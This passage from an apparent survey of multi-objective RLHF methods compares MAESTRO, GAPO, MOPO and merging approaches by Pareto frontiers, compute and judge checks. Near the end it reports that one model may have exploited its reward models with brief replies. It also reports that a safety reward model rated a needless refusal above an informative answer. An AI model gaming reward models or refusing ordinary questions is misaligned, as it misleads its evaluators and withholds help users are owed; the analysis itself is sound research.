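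| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Hypervolume, summary–faithful | Inner product, summary–faithful | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.604 | 9.0 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.645 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.329 | 18.5 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.670 | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.331 | 20.1 |

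MAESTRO's lead on BeaverTails is much larger than the variation between seeds. On summaries, Panacea has the lowest hypervolume but the highest inner product, so the ranking depends on the metric. Its weighted return on summaries ranges from −0.62 to 2.52 across weightings, so a few very good results lift the average.

MORLHF does not appear in these results tables. Lee and colleagues compare it with MAESTRO only in plots, so they give no number for how closely the single model matches the dedicated runs.

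Other figures show that MAESTRO misses part of what other methods reach. On the harmless–helpful pair, its weighted return ranges from 0.76 at its worst weighting to 1.92 at its best, compared with 0.29 to 2.33 for Rewarded Soups. MAESTRO therefore falls short of Rewarded Soups by 0.40 or more for at least one weighting, probably at an end of the grid, where Rewarded Soups uses a dedicated expert. MAESTRO trades some of its best results for improvements in its worst, in line with its training objective.

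Lee and colleagues also describe how a KL penalty can constrain a shared model more than a specialist trained on one objective. Suppose some behaviour stays the same whatever weights are requested. With two objectives and balanced sampling, each reward for that behaviour counts at half its full weight on average, but the penalty applies in full. The penalty is therefore effectively twice as strong as it is for the specialist.

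### Rescaling the gradients

Another approach changes the balance between the objectives during training. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older method, multiple-gradient descent (MGDA). For each objective, MGDA computes a gradient, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the reward fastest. It then moves along the shortest weighted average of these gradients. A small enough step improves every objective, unless no direction improves them all.

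MGDA raises all objectives at the same rate, even if one has little left to gain. Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, so objectives with larger gradients improve faster. A full gradient for every objective would take too much memory, so GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients.

MGDA and GAPO stop at a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every objective. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a point need not be Pareto optimal, so a very different policy might still dominate the result.

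They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on new prompts from that dataset and from HH-RLHF. The first number in each pair is helpfulness and the second is harmlessness.

| Training method | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 2.33, 1.78 | 5.75, 5.25 |
| helpfulness only | 9.52, −11.77 | 9.44, −5.02 |
| harmlessness only | −7.21, 13.05 | −2.53, 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02, 1.83 | 7.62, 5.70 |
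| MGDA | 7.34, 5.94 | 10.90, 8.22 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48, 7.92 | 12.56, 9.82 |
| GAPO, dividing by squared length | 7.67, 6.81 | 12.87, 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate MGDA on both datasets. On HH-RLHF they are also more helpful than the model trained only for helpfulness. That model is far from the helpful end of the frontier on these prompts, so a merged model built from it is at a disadvantage.

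A second method, P-GAPO, covers the frontier by scaling every gradient to length 1 and adding the gradients together, each multiplied by the user's weight. Li and colleagues compared it with MORLHF at four weightings. P-GAPO did better with 40% or 60% of the weight on helpfulness, while MORLHF did slightly better at 20% and 80%. Both methods' frontiers dominated the Rewarded Soups frontier.

The same weights can produce different trade-offs in P-GAPO and MORLHF. Between the ends of a frontier, the gradients of two objectives point in opposite directions. P-GAPO scales each gradient to unit length, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 leave a net push of 0.2 towards the first objective, and training with exact gradients would continue to that end of the frontier. Only equal weights would let it settle in between. In practice, where a run finishes also depends on its length and the noise in its gradients.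 Comparing the two methods' whole frontiers therefore makes more sense than comparing their results at matching weights.

### Thresholds

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a safety threshold, which corresponds to a harmlessness score of 0 in the table above. The starting model already scores 1.78, and Li and colleagues suspect that this is why Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness. The starting score does not explain why helpfulness stopped at 5.02, since GAPO reached 7.48 and easily met the same threshold. Unless the penalties differed, Safe RLHF also fell short of the maximum helpfulness possible under its own threshold.

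Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on five language models and four pairs of objectives, with five runs each. MOPO's main version dominates every baseline in at least 11 of the 20 comparisons. On Zephyr-7B, for example, it scores (0.53, 0.51) on helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with (0.45, 0.48) for PARM, (0.43, 0.46) for Rewards-in-Context and (0.35, 0.33) for MODPO.

PARM dominates MOPO in three comparisons:

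| Model and objectives | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, helpful–harmless | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| phi-1.5, preferred–faithful summaries | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.45 |
| Zephyr-7B, preferred–faithful summaries | 0.52, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.44 |

On Mistral-7B, Rewards-in-Context also dominates MOPO for preferred and faithful summaries, scoring (0.46, 0.44) against MOPO's (0.45, 0.42). Many of the differences in either direction are small compared with the variation between runs. On the OpenChat model, for instance, helpfulness is 0.43 for MOPO (standard deviation 0.05) and 0.40 for Rewards-in-Context (standard deviation 0.04). With five runs each, the difference is about one standard error.

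With three objectives, neither MOPO nor PARM dominates the other. MOPO scores higher on helpfulness (0.39 to 0.31) and humour (0.22 to 0.17), and PARM scores higher on harmlessness (0.23 to 0.17).

These results compare single points rather than frontiers. For each preference-conditioned baseline, Agnihotri and colleagues report the values with the highest rewards across all the preferences they requested. "Highest" is ambiguous with two objectives, and they don't say what rule they used to choose, such as the largest sum. They also plot frontiers for phi-1.5, but each point is an average over a different cluster of test prompts, so some of the spread comes from differences between the prompts, as with the pooled points on Set B.

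One advantage of thresholds when the frontier is unknown is that anyone can check whether a model meets them. In another test, Agnihotri and colleagues required response lengths to stay within set ranges, and MOPO's average lengths fell within them in every case.

### Why the rankings conflict

Li and colleagues find that MORLHF dominates Rewarded Soups, while Kong and colleagues find Rewarded Soups ahead on Beaver. Kong and colleagues' two poor MORLHF runs are enough to explain the conflict, because without them MORLHF is ahead in their results too. The two groups also used different starting models and prompts, but they used the same two reward models, so the reward models cannot explain the conflict.

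Researchers also disagree about how well Rewards-in-Context performs. Agnihotri and colleagues justify using it as a baseline by saying that it outperforms Rewarded Soups and MORLHF, neither of which they run. Kong and colleagues rank it last on all three tasks. Lee and colleagues find that it does worse than Rewarded Soups on BeaverTails but better on summaries by hypervolume. Beating Rewards-in-Context is therefore weak evidence that a method would also beat MORLHF.

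A larger compute budget does not explain which methods win. Lee and colleagues' eleven MORLHF runs took about eleven times as many GPU hours as MAESTRO, yet MAESTRO matched or exceeded them. In Kong and colleagues' study, MORLHF took 944 GPU hours over the three tasks, while Evolutionary Soups took 502, including training its experts. The amount of compute used for each model may still matter. A single MORLHF run took about as long as MAESTRO's only run, and nobody has shown that either had stopped improving.

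Tuning has clearer effects. Bone Soups has a setting that controls how its experts mix the objectives. Lee and colleagues found that the method's frontier collapsed at 0.6, the value its developers recommend, so they used 0.7. They also left out a step that extrapolates beyond the experts, because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set. They trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better frontier each time, so the choice of learning rate is less likely to explain its lead.

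A baseline can perform much worse in a new setting, as Lee and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, another preference-conditioned method. MO-ODPO labels the response with the higher weighted reward in each pair as preferred, then trains on the pairs with DPO. Its developers reported a wide frontier, but in Lee and colleagues' reproduction the frontier collapsed, even after they tried several settings and trained for longer. They suggest that the method needs a starting model that already produces varied responses. The original study also used a larger model and trained all its parameters. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to their own setting and leave MO-ODPO out of the main results.

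The methods may also have different frontiers. MAESTRO adds the requested weights and a description of the objectives to the prompt, and its KL penalty measures divergence from the starting model's behaviour on that longer prompt. The reference policy therefore changes slightly with the request, so the target differs from that of a method with a fixed reference. The effect is probably small, since the same instructions barely changed the starting model's responses.

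### The optimisation gap and the geometric gap

A method's distance from the true frontier has two parts, matching the two causes of shortfall described at the start. The geometric gap is the distance from the frontier to the best result the method could express. The optimisation gap is the distance from that result to the one training found.

Researchers can prove that an optimisation gap exists even when the frontier is unknown. Suppose a model is trained for a particular weighting of the rewards, and another model with the same architecture and trainable parameters earns a higher weighted reward under that weighting. The first model could then have done better. The MORLHF run that scored below the safety expert is an example, provided the two also had the same trainable parameters. The difference in weighted reward is only a minimum for the gap, since both models may be far from the best.

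A geometric gap is much harder to demonstrate by experiment, because a poor result may always be due to poor training. On Assistant, Evolutionary Soups scores 0.732 against 0.746 for MORLHF. Kong and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to the limits of combining frozen experts and call it "the price of controllability". But the same calculation gives a negative value on Beaver and Summary, where Evolutionary Soups beats MORLHF by 0.067 and 0.071. The difference between two trained methods reflects both methods' training errors as well as their limits.

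Another experiment by Kong and colleagues points to an optimisation gap. After evolution finished on Beaver, they continued to train the gating networks with reinforcement learning. Some became strictly better and others became worse. They conclude that the search had nearly converged, but every real improvement means that the gating networks could express a better solution than evolution had found.

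They also estimated how much merging loses by using the same blend for every prompt. For each test prompt, they tried many blends and kept the one with the highest weighted score. On Beaver with equal weights, this raised the average from 0.582 to 0.655, or 12.4%. Part of that gain comes from choosing the best of many responses after seeing their scores. With all the weight on helpfulness, the usual blend is the helpfulness expert, yet choosing the highest-scoring blend for each prompt still raised the score by 6.4%. The experiment therefore overstates what a method could gain by predicting the right blend in advance.

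Another comparison used one blend for all layers instead of a separate blend at each layer. The average weighted score on Beaver fell from 0.776 to 0.750 with Llama-2-7B, but only from 0.806 to 0.804 with Qwen2-7B. If using one blend creates a geometric gap, the gap's practical size depends heavily on the starting model. The smaller difference may also be noise, because the single-blend version was run only once.

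A more direct test would be to train the restricted method to imitate the outputs of a better model. If it can copy them and earn the same rewards, the restriction did not make that result impossible. Failure would be less informative, because the imitation training can fail even when the method is able to express the result.

On two tasks, the published scores place the best compromises far outside the line or triangle joining the specialists. In Li and colleagues' results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a coin flip between the two specialists would average (1.16, 0.64), while GAPO scores (7.48, 7.92). Choosing at random among Agnihotri and colleagues' three specialists would average about −0.28 on helpfulness, −0.27 on humour and −0.07 on harmlessness, while MOPO scores 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. Each frontier may bend inward over smaller stretches elsewhere, but neither has the shape that makes linear scalarisation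 miss every compromise.

### When all methods fall short together

One of Kong and colleagues' results on Assistant shows that agreement between methods can wrongly suggest that they are near the frontier. With 60% of the weight on harmlessness and 40% on humour, five methods have weighted scores between 0.747 and 0.775, but Rewards-in-Context, the weakest method overall, scores 1.000. Its model scores highest in the comparison on both harmlessness and humour.

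That model may have found a better trade-off, or it may have exploited the reward models. Brief, casual replies score well with the humour classifier and contain little for the harmlessness model to penalise. Helpfulness has no weight in this request, so the weighted score would not measure whether the replies were useful. Kong and colleagues don't discuss this result.

It also shows that a model can be capable of a behaviour but fail to produce it when the request calls for it. When the request put all the weight on harmlessness, Rewards-in-Context scored only 0.498 on it, although the same model reached 1.000 with 60% of the weight there.

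The methods in a comparison usually share a starting model, a KL setting and a limit on response length. Lee and colleagues, for example, limit responses to 128 tokens. If one of these choices rules out better compromises, it lowers every method's frontier, so comparing the methods does not reveal the loss.

A short frontier can also be correct. Lee and colleagues paired a faithfulness reward with a different summary reward, and MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, so its frontier collapsed to a single point. Separate MORLHF runs spread out only slightly. The two reward models ranked responses almost independently, so one kind of summary may satisfy both. If so, a method with a wide frontier on this task would be giving up some of one reward unnecessarily.

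### Checks with other judges

Most of these comparisons score responses with the reward models used in training, so a method can improve its measured frontier by exploiting errors in those models. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored the same harmless–helpful responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while the frontier of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the reinforcement-learning methods. Lee and colleagues infer that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the training reward models rather than the goals of harmlessness and helpfulness.

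The check also changed the shape of the frontier. On HH-RLHF, where the new harmlessness model penalised needless refusals, every method did worse on both objectives when most of the weight was on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful enough that refusing is usually right.

Kong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 responses, three for each of ten prompts, and report that it agreed closely with the reward models. Their published grades support this better for harmlessness than for helpfulness. On nine of the ten prompts, the response with the highest safety score also received Claude's highest harmlessness grade or tied for it. For all five requests for something harmful or offensive, Claude picked the same most helpful response as the reward model. On the five innocuous questions it always preferred a different response,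 although three of those differences were 0.02 or less.

Two responses show what the reward models' scores fail to capture. One model refused to say whether it knew much about drug testing. The safety reward model gave this refusal 0.81 and a plain, informative answer 0.69. Claude gave both full marks for harmlessness, but for helpfulness it gave the refusal 0.10 and the answer 0.80. Another response wrongly denied that people can buy weapons illegally on the dark web. It scored 0.82 from the helpfulness reward model and 0.30 from Claude. Kong and colleagues leave a full human evaluation to future work.

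Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, with 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for harmlessness. The two versions of GAPO had nearly equal average rewards on HH-RLHF, 11.19 and 11.23, but GPT-4o clearly favoured the version that divides by the gradient's length. GPT-4o assessed only GAPO's single compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness, so their evidence that P-GAPO has a better frontier than MORLHF comes entirely from the reward models used in training.
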